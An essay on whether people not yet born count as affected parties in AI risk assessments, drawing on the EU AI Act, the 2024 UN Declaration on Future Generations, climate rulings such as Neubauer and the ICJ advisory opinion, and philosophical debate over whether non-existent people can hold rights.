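# Future generations as affected parties in AI risk assessment

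## Who counts as affected, and by which risks

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and organisations that use them, carry out risk assessments to identify what harm a system could do and to whom. These assessments normally cover living people, such as patients, job applicants, benefit claimants and workers. Whether they should also cover people who do not exist yet is a question for human rights law and moral philosophy as much as for AI policy. The question has become pressing because some researchers and developers think advanced AI could cause human extinction or fix the world's values and institutions so firmly that nobody born later could change them. Either outcome would have consequences long after everyone now alive has died.

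### What an impact assessment does

An impact assessment is a structured review, before or during a system's use, of how the system may affect people and their rights. *A Human Rights Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, by BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility, uses the term for both risk assessment, which deals with potential impacts, and the study of impacts that have already happened. Extinction can only be assessed in advance, because no one would be left to study it afterward.

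The human-rights version of the practice follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should act with due diligence to avoid infringing the rights of others and address the harms they are involved in. In practice, this requires a company to first identify the people it could affect.

Under Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, certain organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use high-risk AI systems. They must identify the categories of people concerned and then set out the specific risks of harm to those same categories, as the legal text quoted in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) shows. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats the article as a model for assessment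 more widely, in which assessors first identify the affected groups, then describe the foreseeable impacts, specify oversight and mitigation, and reconsider deployment if they cannot control the risks well enough.

The list of affected people limits which harms an assessment considers. For example, a city welfare office might want software to flag suspicious benefit claims. If the staff list claimants and caseworkers but forget the claimants' children, nobody will ask what happens to a child whose parent wrongly loses the money for three months, though the child is harmed all the same. Harms to people born after the assessment is filed could be missed in the same way.

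An *affected party* is anyone whose rights or interests the assessors must consider, whether or not that person can take part in the assessment. Assessors rely heavily on talking to people. In *Stakeholder Engagement*, the Danish Institute for Human Rights devotes a large part of its guidance on digital projects to engaging with the people whose rights are at stake. Someone born in 2071 cannot answer a questionnaire in 2026, but neither can a newborn baby or a patient in a coma, and few would exclude them for that reason. The need for someone else to speak for people who cannot take part is a practical difficulty, and it doesn't settle whether they count.

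AI developers often describe risk by starting from the hazard rather than the people affected. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists the loss of control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. No particular people appear in that list. It is fairly easy to identify who a cyberattack would affect, such as a hospital's patients or a bank's customers. This is harder for extinction, because the people affected could be only the roughly eight billion now alive, or also everyone who would have come after them.

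### Duties to someone and duties to no one in particular

Counting as affected is a fairly modest status, weaker than holding a right. The difference is easiest to see in a promise. In *In Defense of Directed Duties*, Jonker (2017) imagines promising Stephanie that he will help her move house. He ought to help, and he also owes it to her. If he stays in bed instead, he does something wrong and also wrongs Stephanie.

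This is a *directed duty*, which someone owes to a particular person who has a corresponding right. Stephanie is the *rights-holder*, the person who is owed the duty and is wronged if it is breached. She can complain, accept an apology, or release him from the duty in advance. Her neighbour may think it disgraceful to break promises, but cannot forgive the breach because it does not wrong the neighbour.

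A general duty not to waste water, unlike the promise, is *undirected*, meaning that it is owed to no one in particular. A man who leaves his garden hose running all night, in a country with plenty of rain, does something he should not do, but it is hard to find a person who could tell him, "You owed it to me to turn that off." His duty may be just as binding as the promise, and breaking it may do even more damage.

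The same act can fall under either heading, depending on the circumstances. If the man lives in a village where everyone shares one well, and there is a drought, his neighbours plausibly do have a claim on him. Much of the dispute about future people is over whether they have a claim of this kind. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to ruin the planet for them, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether present people owe it *to* them not to do so, or simply ought not to do it.

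There is also disagreement about what makes a duty owed to a particular person. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) discusses control, demand and interest theories. Roughly, control theories hold that someone owes me a duty because I can waive or enforce it; demand theories, because I have the standing to demand that they perform it; and interest theories, because it protects an interest of mine. An unborn person can't waive or demand anything today, so the interest theory seems the easiest of these to apply to future people.

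It has a difficulty of its own, however. *Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status* starts from two common ideas. One is that claim-rights, meaning rights to some conduct from somebody else, always correlate with directed duties. The other is that rights aim to protect their holders' interests. The essay argues that anyone who accepts both will find it hard to explain why violations in general wrong the right-holder, rather than just setting back an interest. The puzzle applies to all rights, including Stephanie's, but it suggests that showing that future people will have interests does not yet show that a careless decision in 2026 wrongs them.

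International documents differ on whether future generations have rights or only interests. The Maastricht Principles, which legal experts adopted in February 2023, recognise future generations as holders of human rights. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* calls this their most important contribution, in contrast to UN instruments that refer only to future generations' "interests". The 2024 UN Declaration on Future Generations keeps to the more cautious approach. Recognising rights brings obligations, and those that OpenGlobalRights draws from the Principles include providing remedies and representatives who can go to court for people not yet born. If future generations have only interests, officials must weigh them but may decide that other considerations matter more.

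### Living, future and merely possible people

"Future generations" is a loose phrase. The OpenGlobalRights article discusses people "being born daily", then those born centuries from now, and then children and youth, as the people closest in time to the generations to come. But children are already alive, and protecting them doesn't require a theory of unborn rights-holders. It is easier to say who counts as a future generation if we specify a decision and a date. Suppose that in December 2026 a company has to decide whether to deploy a very capable AI model.

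Hanna is six years old that month. She is one of the *living people*, meaning everyone alive when the company takes the decision, children included. She could easily be alive in 2100, when she would be eighty, and some babies born in 2026 will probably see the 2120s. Even assessors who cared only about the living would therefore have to look about a century ahead, much further than most do. Some writers place the start of the "far future" at roughly this distance. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) suggest that it begins 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology.

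Otto, who will be born in 2071, is one of the *future people*, those who do not exist yet but will. Nobody in 2026 can identify him, but barring a catastrophe, there will very probably be people his age. A baby born the week after the company's decision belongs in Otto's group, not Hanna's, because the dividing line is the moment of decision.

*Merely possible people* are people who could have existed but never will. Suppose humanity dies out before 2071, and some couple would otherwise have had a daughter, Ruth, that year. Ruth is then a merely possible person. Extinction would add enormously to the number of such people, but ordinary events add to it too. For example, two people who miss each other at a party may never have the children they would otherwise have had.

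In 2026 nobody can tell Otto from Ruth. "A child born in Leeds in 2071" might describe a future person or no one who ever lives, depending on what happens in between, including what the company does. With most affected parties, assessors can first establish who exists and then ask how the decision will treat them, but here the decision may help determine who will exist.

It also means that an argument for one of these groups may not apply to another. It is settled law almost everywhere that children have rights, but this proves nothing about Otto. Even if someone showed that Otto has rights now or will have them, including Ruth would take another argument.

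### Extinction and lock-in

Clarke and Whittlestone sort the possible long-term effects of AI by what they would do to the far future. AI could raise or lower the chance of a global catastrophe, of premature human extinction, or of important features of the world becoming "locked in" for an extremely long time. It could also bring about some other persistent change, for better or worse, such as the end of all disease.

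*Extinction risk* is the chance that all humans die or that no more are born. By this definition, humanity would go extinct even if everyone now alive reached old age, so long as no more children were born. By contrast, a global catastrophe such as Clarke and Whittlestone's example of a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions would leave survivors who could have descendants.

*Lock-in* is a state of the world in which values, rulers or institutions are fixed so firmly that later people cannot change them. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a robust totalitarian regime that AI helps keep in power for an extremely long time. An institution is not locked in just because it lasts. Many have lasted for centuries even though people could have abolished them, and people did abolish some of them.

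Clarke and Whittlestone described several ways AI might contribute to disaster, such as by speeding up biotechnology so that dangerous pathogens become easier to engineer, or by automating military decisions that then escalate a conflict by mistake. By late 2026 governments and AI companies were giving great weight to a more direct danger, the loss of human control over AI itself. In September twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Kenya, declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", in a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reported Andy Burnham's warning of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully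 understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. It also sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, presents human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Amodei objects to treating disaster as having a fixed probability. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose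 control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. If he is right, loss of control belongs in an impact assessment, because such an assessment reviews people's choices. Neither the leaders' statement nor the British announcement mentions people not yet born.

Who is affected by a loss of control depends greatly on whether it ends in extinction, lock-in, or neither. Suppose the company's decision leads to lock-in in 2040, and Otto is born into it thirty-one years later. He can look back at 2026 and complain that people he never met closed off choices he would otherwise have had. He may or may not be right that they wronged him, but he exists to make the complaint and has to live with the result.

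If the decision leads to extinction in 2040, Hanna dies at twenty and has a clear claim against the people who caused it. A boy born in 2030 dies with her at ten. He was a future person when the company decided, so the victims of extinction can include future people born between the decision and the disaster. But Otto and everyone else who would have been born after 2040 are merely possible people, like Ruth.

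If only people who exist at some time can count as affected, an assessment of extinction leaves out the loss of all later generations and includes only the harm to people alive during the disaster. That harm still includes billions of deaths, so the risk would remain large. But if we simply count the people affected, a bad regime locked in for a thousand years affects many more than extinction does, because people continue to be born under it. Many would find that backwards and suspect a mistake in the method of counting.

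These cases raise the questions of whether unborn people can hold rights against present decisions and whether an assessment needs them to. Someone who thinks unborn people cannot hold such rights could still want to include Otto on the form, since an affected party may have interests at stake without having a right, and Otto will have interests if he is born. Or the company might have an undirected duty not to foreclose the future, which would apply even if it owed Otto nothing. Ruth's case is harder because it is far from clear that someone who never exists has any interests.

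## The UN Declaration and the courts: protecting interests without granting rights

Legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles in February 2023, and no government signed them. In September 2024, world leaders at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York adopted the Pact for the Future by consensus, with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). In the Declaration they pledge to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations, a phrase that occurs eleven times. The Declaration never mentions any rights of future generations.

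### What governments agreed to

The preamble defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist" and that "will inherit this planet". This includes Otto, born in 2071, but not Hanna, who is six in 2026. The Declaration deals with children and youth separately, as "agents of change". Read literally, the definition also excludes Ruth, who never lives and so inherits nothing. *Back to the Future*, a legal commentary on the summit, welcomes the definition. International law previously had no agreed definition, and some scholars had counted living children among future generations.

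Governments promise in the Declaration to respect, protect and promote human rights "for all", and a lawyer could argue that "all" includes the unborn. The commitment on health comes closest to giving future generations a right. Governments pledge to protect "the right to the enjoyment of the highest attainable standard" of health, so as to promote well-being "for present and future generations". This wording includes future people as beneficiaries but doesn't name who holds the right.

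The Declaration covers emerging technologies in general, and states pledge to "mitigate the associated risks" through governance at all levels. They also promise to promote "forward-looking, evidence-based impact assessments", develop "stronger anticipatory risk analyses" and prepare for future global shocks. The Declaration does not mention AI, which governments dealt with in the Global Digital Compact.

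In the UN Declaration, governments make promises about their own policymaking. Impact assessments appear in a clause on national and global accounting, next to a proposal to look beyond gross domestic product as a measure of progress. The clause places no duty on AI companies, though a government that wanted companies to assess long-term effects could cite it in support.

### How the rights language dropped out

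The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, the first version of the declaration, attributes rights to future generations in three places. One concerns prosperity and sustainable development, another concerns health, and the third is a general promise to fulfil their "needs, interests and rights". The ambassadors of the Netherlands and Jamaica led the negotiations, and the United Nations' list of drafts and letters dates the draft to 26 March 2024.

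In May, negotiators removed two of the three references to future generations' rights in the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*. They changed future generations' "rights" to thrive into their "ability" to thrive, and cut the word "rights" from the general promise. Future generations' right to health remained in July's *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, but negotiators removed it in August's *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*.

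| Text (2024) | Prosperity and development | Health | Special Envoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | "rights of future generations to thrive" | "rights of future generations" to health | "Encourage" an appointment |
| Revision 1, May | "ability of future generations to thrive" | Future generations to enjoy "the same right" | "Encourage" an appointment |
| Revision 2, July | "opportunity for future generations to thrive" | "right of future generations" to health | "Request" an appointment |
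| Revision 3, August | "opportunity for future generations to thrive" | "the right", with no holder named | "Take note" of the proposal |
| Final, September | "opportunity for future generations to thrive" | "the right", with no holder named | "Take note" of the proposal |

*Back to the Future* attributes the pressure to a number of authoritarian governments, backed by the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. They wanted the text to focus on sustainable development instead of human rights. Several Western governments, especially in the European Union, pushed for the opposite. Surya Deva, the UN special rapporteur on the right to development, also objected to the draft. "We cannot merely talk about the needs and interests of future generations," he said, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*.

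The outcome does not show that states deliberated and concluded that unborn people cannot hold rights. In August the two ambassadors put the third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Many states objected, and *Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024) goes through the contested paragraphs one by one.

Surasky reported that the objectors included the United States, Russia and several members of the Group of 77, and that they challenged eleven of the thirteen commitments. The disagreements were about the right to development, the meaning of "family", migration, redress for colonial rule and nuclear weapons. Surasky concluded that these familiar divisions were the main obstacles, and that they had little to do with the novelty of bringing absent generations into politics. The objections cannot explain why future generations lost the right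 to health, because negotiators had already taken it away from them in the text that states objected to.

Some other changes may matter more for extinction risk. The first three drafts included a call for "safe, secure" and "trustworthy" technology, but from August onward the text mentions only the "responsible and ethical use" of technology. The August draft included the aim of "a safer world without nuclear weapons", but the final version does not.

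### What has happened since 2024

The Declaration's main institutional proposal was a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would press for long-term thinking across the UN. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) recounts that, weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said the Secretary-General intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN's progress tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the terms of reference as complete and the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms.

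The General Assembly will hold a high-level meeting during its eighty-third session, in 2028, to review how far states have carried out the Declaration, and the Secretary-General will prepare a report for it. Until then, the work will be done mostly by officials, including a planned network of contact people across UN bodies, and by a group of sympathetic states that Jamaica and the Netherlands convened.

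The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026. According to Tilbury, the strategy commits the Commission to foresight and impact assessments. It also adds a "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effect on young people, to the EU's formal rules for preparing legislation. The check should help Hanna, but it might not pick up a harm that begins in 2090.

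### Rulings that protected living people

Judges have had to be more precise than diplomats about who holds a right, because a case needs a claimant. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found a way to protect future generations without giving rights to people not yet born. In *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer and other complainants, many of them young, challenged the country's climate law. The law required Germany to cut its emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, but it did not specify enough about reductions after that date.

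The judges reasoned that Germany can emit only so much more carbon dioxide if it is to help keep warming within the agreed limits, so whatever it emits before 2030 reduces what it can emit afterwards. Because nearly everything people did, from heating a flat to driving to work, still caused emissions, a generous allowance in the 2020s would force the state to restrict people's freedom drastically in the 2030s. By then the restrictions might well be lawful, because there would be no other way to protect the climate, so the complainants had to be able to object earlier, while there was still a choice. The court ordered parliament to set out the path beyond 2030 in more detail.

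The right-holders in *Neubauer* were living people, and the freedom at stake was their own later in life. The court stated that unborn people and future generations have no individual fundamental rights. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind, but the judges treated this as an objective duty, which corresponds to an undirected duty. The argument about freedom also did not help the complainants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, because German restrictions would not apply to them.

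Colombia's Supreme Court had gone further in 2018. Twenty-five children and young people sued over deforestation in the Amazon, relying on their own rights to life, health and a healthy environment. The court ruled for them and reasoned that the protection of fundamental rights extends to the unborn, who deserve the same environmental conditions as the living. It also recognised the Colombian Amazon as a subject of rights and ordered the government to draw up an "intergenerational pact" to protect it. The claimants would probably have won without the unborn, so the ruling is weaker evidence for the rights of the unborn than it first appears.

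In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided three climate cases together. It rejected a claim by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other states, and another by a former French mayor. It ruled in favour of KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of Swiss women with an average age of 73. The court found that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life by failing to protect them adequately from the effects of climate change.

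Here too, the right-holders were living people. The judges said that states' obligations under the European Convention extend to individuals currently alive. They also said that later generations will bear a growing burden and have "no possibility of participating" in today's decisions, as quoted by Lawrence, a legal scholar at the University of Tasmania. The court relaxed its rules on who may bring a case partly because of this disadvantage. *Back to the Future* calls the approach duty-based, meaning that the judges focused on what Switzerland had to do and did not rely on rights of future generations.

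### Two advisory opinions in July 2025

Two international courts then considered future generations more directly, in advisory opinions. An advisory opinion answers a legal question without deciding a dispute between parties, so neither court had to identify a particular victim.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was the bolder of the two. It identified "an emerging trend towards recognising future generations as rights holders", as Lawrence reports, and cited the Maastricht Principles. It described humanity as a moral and legal community that endures over time, and held that climate measures should not place disproportionate burdens on either present or future generations. Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, reads the opinion as recognising that human rights have collective dimensions, which states owe to present and future generations alike. On this view, humanity as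 a whole, including the unborn, holds the rights. The court left unclear whether anyone could bring a claim on behalf of the unborn.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and advises UN bodies, what states must do to protect the climate "for present and future generations", and what legal consequences follow for "peoples and individuals" of both. The court replied that present generations are "trustees of humanity", who should preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. It required states to have "due regard for the interests of future generations" when they decide on policies to fulfil their legal obligations.

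The court said that this idea, which lawyers call intergenerational equity, guides the interpretation of existing rules "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law". A judge may use it to choose between two readings of a treaty but not to invent an obligation that no treaty or custom contains. The court also said that whether individuals can bring claims depends on the treaties that apply to them. The opinion therefore requires states to consider future people's interests but gives future people no rights of their own.

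Julia Sebutinde, the court's vice-president, criticised her colleagues for leaving part of the question unanswered. In a separate opinion, she concluded that states owe their climate obligations "not only to present generations but also to future generations", which makes these obligations directed duties, owed in part to the unborn. According to Foster, she took account of both the Maastricht Principles and the UN Declaration, though governments had avoided rights language in the Declaration. Lawrence agrees with her criticism but notes that she did not explain why the duty to prevent harm to other states should extend to people in other times.

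Commentators disagree about the value of the majority's formula. Waswa, in *Future Generations Have ‘Interests’*, presents it as a bold step that makes future generations' interests justiciable, so that a court could rule on them. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, thinks it demands only minimal action and ignores the human rights of future people. Lawrence worries that a ministry could write that it has considered future generations and then carry on as before.

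Foster offers a way to make the phrase more specific. "Due regard" is becoming a legal test in several fields, and it may require officials to analyse the interests in question. It might also forbid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on future generations, although the court did not go that far. Any form that asks AI assessors to consider future people would have the same problem with vagueness. Assessors could tick a box marked "future generations considered" without analysing anything, which would be harder to do if the form asked which harms would still be felt in 2100 and on what evidence.

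### Does talk of the unborn distract from the living?

Stephen Humphreys, who teaches international law at the London School of Economics, argued in *Against Future Generations* (2022) that appeals to future generations do harm by obscuring what people alive now owe one another. Climate change is already hurting people, often those who did least to cause it. If lawyers speak of "the present generation" burdening a future one, they treat an oil executive and a farmer in a flooded delta as jointly responsible to the unborn, which hides the farmer's claim against the executive.

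The concern also has a diplomatic side. Lawrence suggests that the International Court of Justice may have avoided the subject for fear of seeming to favour developed over developing countries. The UN Declaration gives Humphreys some support. Surasky complained that its commitments were so general that keeping them would benefit current generations too, and that they offered nothing specific to future ones. The pledges on education, migration and health would read almost the same without their references to future generations.

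Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla replied in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023) that the language is compatible with justice among the living. The history of the 2025 opinion supports their view. Lalonde traces the opinion to six years of campaigning by young people from Pacific island nations, who are among those most affected by climate change. Vanuatu, which led the request at the UN, argued in court that states must "respect" and "ensure" the rights of future generations. These campaigners had strong claims as living victims, and evidently did not think that mentioning the unborn would weaken those claims.

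Lawrence's reply, *International Law Must Respond to the Reality of Future Generations* (2023), defended obligations to future people as well as present ones. In his later note on the court's opinion, he grants that strong climate action now helps both groups, but argues that law that stops there does not fully account for harms that worsen over time. A government could meet a 2035 target by putting off the expensive changes, leaving people not yet born to pay for them. He therefore wants short-term, intermediate and long-term targets.

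Humphreys answered both replies in a rejoinder, *Taking Future Generations Seriously* (2023), and kept his position. *Back to the Future* cites the original article and the rejoinder together for the view that attention should stay on current generations. Humphreys can point out that duties to living children already reach far into the century. Those duties cover much of what Lawrence wants, but duties owed only to the living give a government no reason to avoid a harm that falls entirely after everyone alive today has died. Lawrence seems right about that, even if Humphreys is also right about how politicians tend to use the phrase.

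Aoife Nolan, a scholar of children's rights, warns against conflating children with people not yet born. Nearly every state has accepted binding duties to children under the Convention on the Rights of the Child. If lawyers present a ten-year-old claimant as a representative of future generations, they risk making her settled rights look as doubtful as those of people who do not yet exist. They also risk treating her as a symbol rather than as a claimant with her own case.

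Vanuatu also treated future generations like living children when it asked states to consider the "best interests of future generations of children". That standard comes from the law on living children, and Vanuatu did not show that it applies to the unborn. An AI assessment should therefore list the two groups separately, with one entry for Hanna and another for Otto.

### What carries over from climate to AI

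People born in 2071 have no more say over the deployment of an AI model in 2026 than over a coal plant, so the European Court's reason for relaxing its rules applies to AI as well as to climate change. That reason supports letting someone speak for future people, whether or not they have rights.

The "due regard" requirement might also apply to AI. The legal scholar Jochen Rauber, whom Lawrence cites, has observed that it is not limited to climate. But it works only through existing rules. Judges in climate cases had the Paris Agreement, with its temperature goal, and a long-standing duty to prevent environmental harm. No treaty sets a comparable limit on extinction risk from AI, so lawyers would have to start from general human rights treaties, such as those protecting the right to life.

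The evidence is also less settled for AI than for climate change. The International Court of Justice set a stringent standard of care partly because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established", whereas experts still disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause extinction. In an individual opinion that Lalonde discusses, Judge Hilary Charlesworth distinguished prevention, which deals with risk, from precaution, which deals with uncertainty. A legal case about AI extinction would depend heavily on precaution, and Charlesworth criticised the court for not explaining how that principle applies even to climate change. The court did say that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty, which would help such a case.

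The ruling in *Neubauer* depended on an estimate of the remaining carbon budget, which let the judges show how using it up early would restrict the complainants later. A living child might make a similar complaint about AI that locked in political institutions for her lifetime, but nobody can calculate how much each new model reduces her freedom. The court also took the view that people may need to object before the harm arrives because it will be too late afterward, and that view does apply to AI. Lalonde notes that courts usually act only once at least part of the harm has happened. But extinction might come with no partial harm beforehand.

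Humphreys's objection also applies differently to AI. In the climate cases, the worst effects fall on later people while the living bear much of the burden of preventing them. An AI catastrophe would kill living people too, so concern for them is already a strong reason to prevent it. His warning applies better to a company that writes at length about humanity's distant future while its software wrongly stops people's benefits today. It also applies when caution delays a useful medical system, because living patients could die as a result.

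The judges in all these cases assumed that later generations will exist and inherit the climate left to them. None had to decide what states owe to people whom a disaster would prevent from being born.

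## Whether someone who does not exist can hold a right

In *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stated that unborn people have no fundamental rights. Philosophers have a short argument for the same conclusion about moral rights, which they call the *non-existence objection*. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, describes it as the most common argument against attributing rights to future people. It goes like this:

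1. Every right needs a holder.
2. Only what exists can have properties, and holding a right is a property.
3. Future people do not exist.
4. Therefore, future people hold no rights now.

Griffith quotes several versions of this argument. Richard De George wrote in 1981 that future generations do not exist now, so they cannot be "the present bearer or subject of anything, including rights". He thought this followed from the present tense of the verb "to have". Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek agreed twenty years later: "Unborn people simply cannot have anything." Ruth Macklin, also writing in 1981, argued that rights belong to actual persons and that future generations consist only of possible ones. This puts Otto, who will be born in 2071, in the same class as Ruth, who will never be born. But Macklin added that even if we believe such people will one day be actual, their rights do not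 exist until they do.

Her addition allows that Otto will have rights from 2071 onward. The dispute is about whether anything done in 2026 can violate them.

In *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, Earl (2011) presents the objection as three claims that each sound plausible but cannot all be true: future generations have rights, they do not exist, and only what exists can have rights. He rejects the first claim and also denies that we have any duties *to* future people. His daughter was five when he wrote, and he accepts that he has duties to her that concern the year 2091, when she will be eighty-five. But he concludes that he owes nothing yet to a future granddaughter who might also be alive then.

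### A device with a 150-year timer

Beckerman and Pasek tested their view on a hard case, a bomb set to explode in two hundred years. They agreed that it would harm many people, but denied that planting it violated anyone's rights, because the victims had no rights when it was planted.

In December 2026 a man buries a bomb in an empty field and sets it to go off in 150 years, when everyone alive in 2026 will be dead. By 2176 there is a village on the field, and the explosion kills an eight-year-old girl called Mira.

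Defenders of the objection can agree that the man did something terrible. But they deny that he wronged *Mira*, in the sense of breaking a duty he owed to her. They argue that she had no rights for him to violate when he dug the hole, and that he was dead by the time she had any.

In another version of the case, a crew that includes Otto, who is forty-nine, finds the device in 2120 and disarms it. Mira is born in 2168, grows up in the village and never learns that anything was buried there. It is much less obvious in this version that the man wronged her, although he did the same thing in 2026.

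### Choices and interests

Whether Mira can have a right against the man depends partly on what rights are for. According to the *choice theory*, also called the control theory of directed duties, rights correspond only to duties that someone can permissibly waive or enforce. Hillel Steiner, a leading defender of the theory, describes it this way in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*.

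The choice theory yields a version of the objection that is harder to answer, because it does not depend on the verb "to have". Mira cannot release the man from his duty in 2026, because she does not exist. She cannot do it in 2176 either, because he broke the duty 150 years earlier and has been dead for most of that time. She can never control what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this as an unchangeable asymmetry of power between people whose lives do not overlap. If the choice theory is right, the asymmetry prevents Mira from ever holding a right against the man, even after she is born. A child born in 2027 is better placed, since she could grow up and confront him while the device was still in the ground.

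Under the *interest theory*, which doesn't require control, people have rights to the things in which their interest is weighty enough to create duties for others (Woods 2016, *The Rights of (Future) Humans Qua Humans*). The theory covers future people more easily because an act can damage an interest that does not exist yet, whereas a waiver has to come before the act it permits. Mira's interest in staying alive begins in 2168 at the earliest, but the man's digging in 2026 still destroys it.

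Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, observe that interest theorists have typically given rights *now* to anyone who will definitely exist later with significant interests. But if someone can't have rights now because she does not yet exist, it seems that she can't have interests now either, so interest theorists need some further argument to answer the objection.

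Still, there are reasons to prefer it to the choice theory. On the usual version of that theory, as Steiner and Vallentyne set it out, young children have no rights because they cannot yet make choices of the relevant kind. Hanna, at six, would then have no more rights than Otto. Almost every government has accepted that children have rights, so many people will doubt the choice theory even before they consider the unborn.

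Steiner and Vallentyne also concede that time-bombs pose a problem for the theory. They imagine someone who sets a bomb today that is certain to kill an adult who will come into existence, fully formed, tomorrow. They write that it is "at least arguable" that setting the bomb wrongs her, even though she has no rights when it is set, but they leave the matter open. They object that the interest theory could permit others to use force on a competent adult for his own good, for example to stop him smoking.

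Vallentyne proposes a hybrid view that protects people's choices first, and their interests where they have made no valid choice. A competent smoker can then refuse interference, while children and future people still have their interests protected. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, also put choice first but include future people. They derive human rights from what anyone needs to act at all, such as life, health and food. If people have such rights simply because they are human, future humans will have them too. Mira would have these rights even if she could not send the man a waiver. But her having rights in the future doesn't explain how they could bind someone in 2026.

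### Feinberg: protecting an interest before it exists

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, held that the beings who can have rights are those who have, or can have, interests. He admitted that future people have no actual interests yet, but he thought it made sense to protect an interest before it becomes actual. He took his model from the law on unborn children. The law reserves property left to an unborn child on condition that she is born, and it lets her sue after birth if someone's negligence injured her in the womb.

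Feinberg extended this to generations centuries away. He thought their remoteness troubles us less than not knowing who they will be. He compared them to shadowy forms in the distance. Even if we can't tell who they are or how many there are, we have a duty not to throw bombs toward them if we can see that they are human. The man with the device has done the equivalent across 150 years, so on Feinberg's account Mira has a claim against him, provided that she is eventually born.

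Unlike future generations, the people in the distance and the child in the womb already exist. Earl argues that potential people do not have the rights of actual people, just as he had no right to his state's one per cent sales tax discount for senior citizens when he was under forty, although he was potentially a seventy-year-old.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than Earl wants. He could not claim the discount at forty, but he could object then if someone emptied the pension fund he was going to live on at seventy. Feinberg had that kind of protection in mind, where a duty today protects a later interest. However, Earl already exists to own the pension. Feinberg's legal examples make it look ordinary to protect future interests now, but they don't quite show that someone who does not exist can hold the right.

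Feinberg's account also depends on the assumption, made at the start of his essay, that human beings will still exist in five hundred years. This assumption is harmless in the case of the device, but it is in doubt when the risk is extinction.

It is unclear what Feinberg should say if Otto's crew disarms the device. He likened the law's protection of the unborn to a fence around a newly seeded flower bed. In this case, the man breaks the fence in 2026 and the crew mends it in 2120, long before anything comes up. The man has violated Mira's right if it is a right that nobody break the fence, but not if it is a right not to suffer the damage. Feinberg wrote that future interests need protection from "invasions that can take place now", which fits the stricter reading, but the principle that potential interests deserve protection is compatible with both.

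### Gosseries: rights that begin after the duty

One can accept every step of the objection and still hold that the man wronged Mira. She has no rights in 2026, but she has them in 2176, and he violates them then. *On Future Generations' Future Rights* (Gosseries, 2008) defends future rights of this kind. According to *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris, 2026), the proposal rejects what Gosseries called the "obligation-right contemporaneity requirement", the assumption that a duty and the corresponding right must exist at the same time.

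The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that future people will have rights when they live, that their interests then will determine what those rights are, and that our actions now can affect those interests. If severely frustrating an interest can violate a right, it follows that we can violate the rights of people who do not exist yet. De George's remark about the verb "to have" would matter only if existing rights were the only possible limit on what people may do today.

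A more ordinary case supports this. Suppose a careless worker lets a sliver of glass fall into a jar of baby food, and a year and a half later the glass injures a baby whose parents had not met when the worker sealed the jar. It would be very odd to say that the baby has no complaint because the mistake came before he existed.

Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, calls such duties "obligations with advance effect" and quotes the philosopher Derek Bell, who thinks that every duty based on human rights works this way. Actions come before their effects, so the duty always comes before the right needs protecting. This point is useful, but it probably overstates the similarity between duties to living people and duties to future people. Someone who may drink poisoned milk tomorrow morning is alive tonight, and most people would say that she already has a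 right that nobody poison it. The jar of baby food is closer to Mira's case because the victim did not yet exist at the time of the act.

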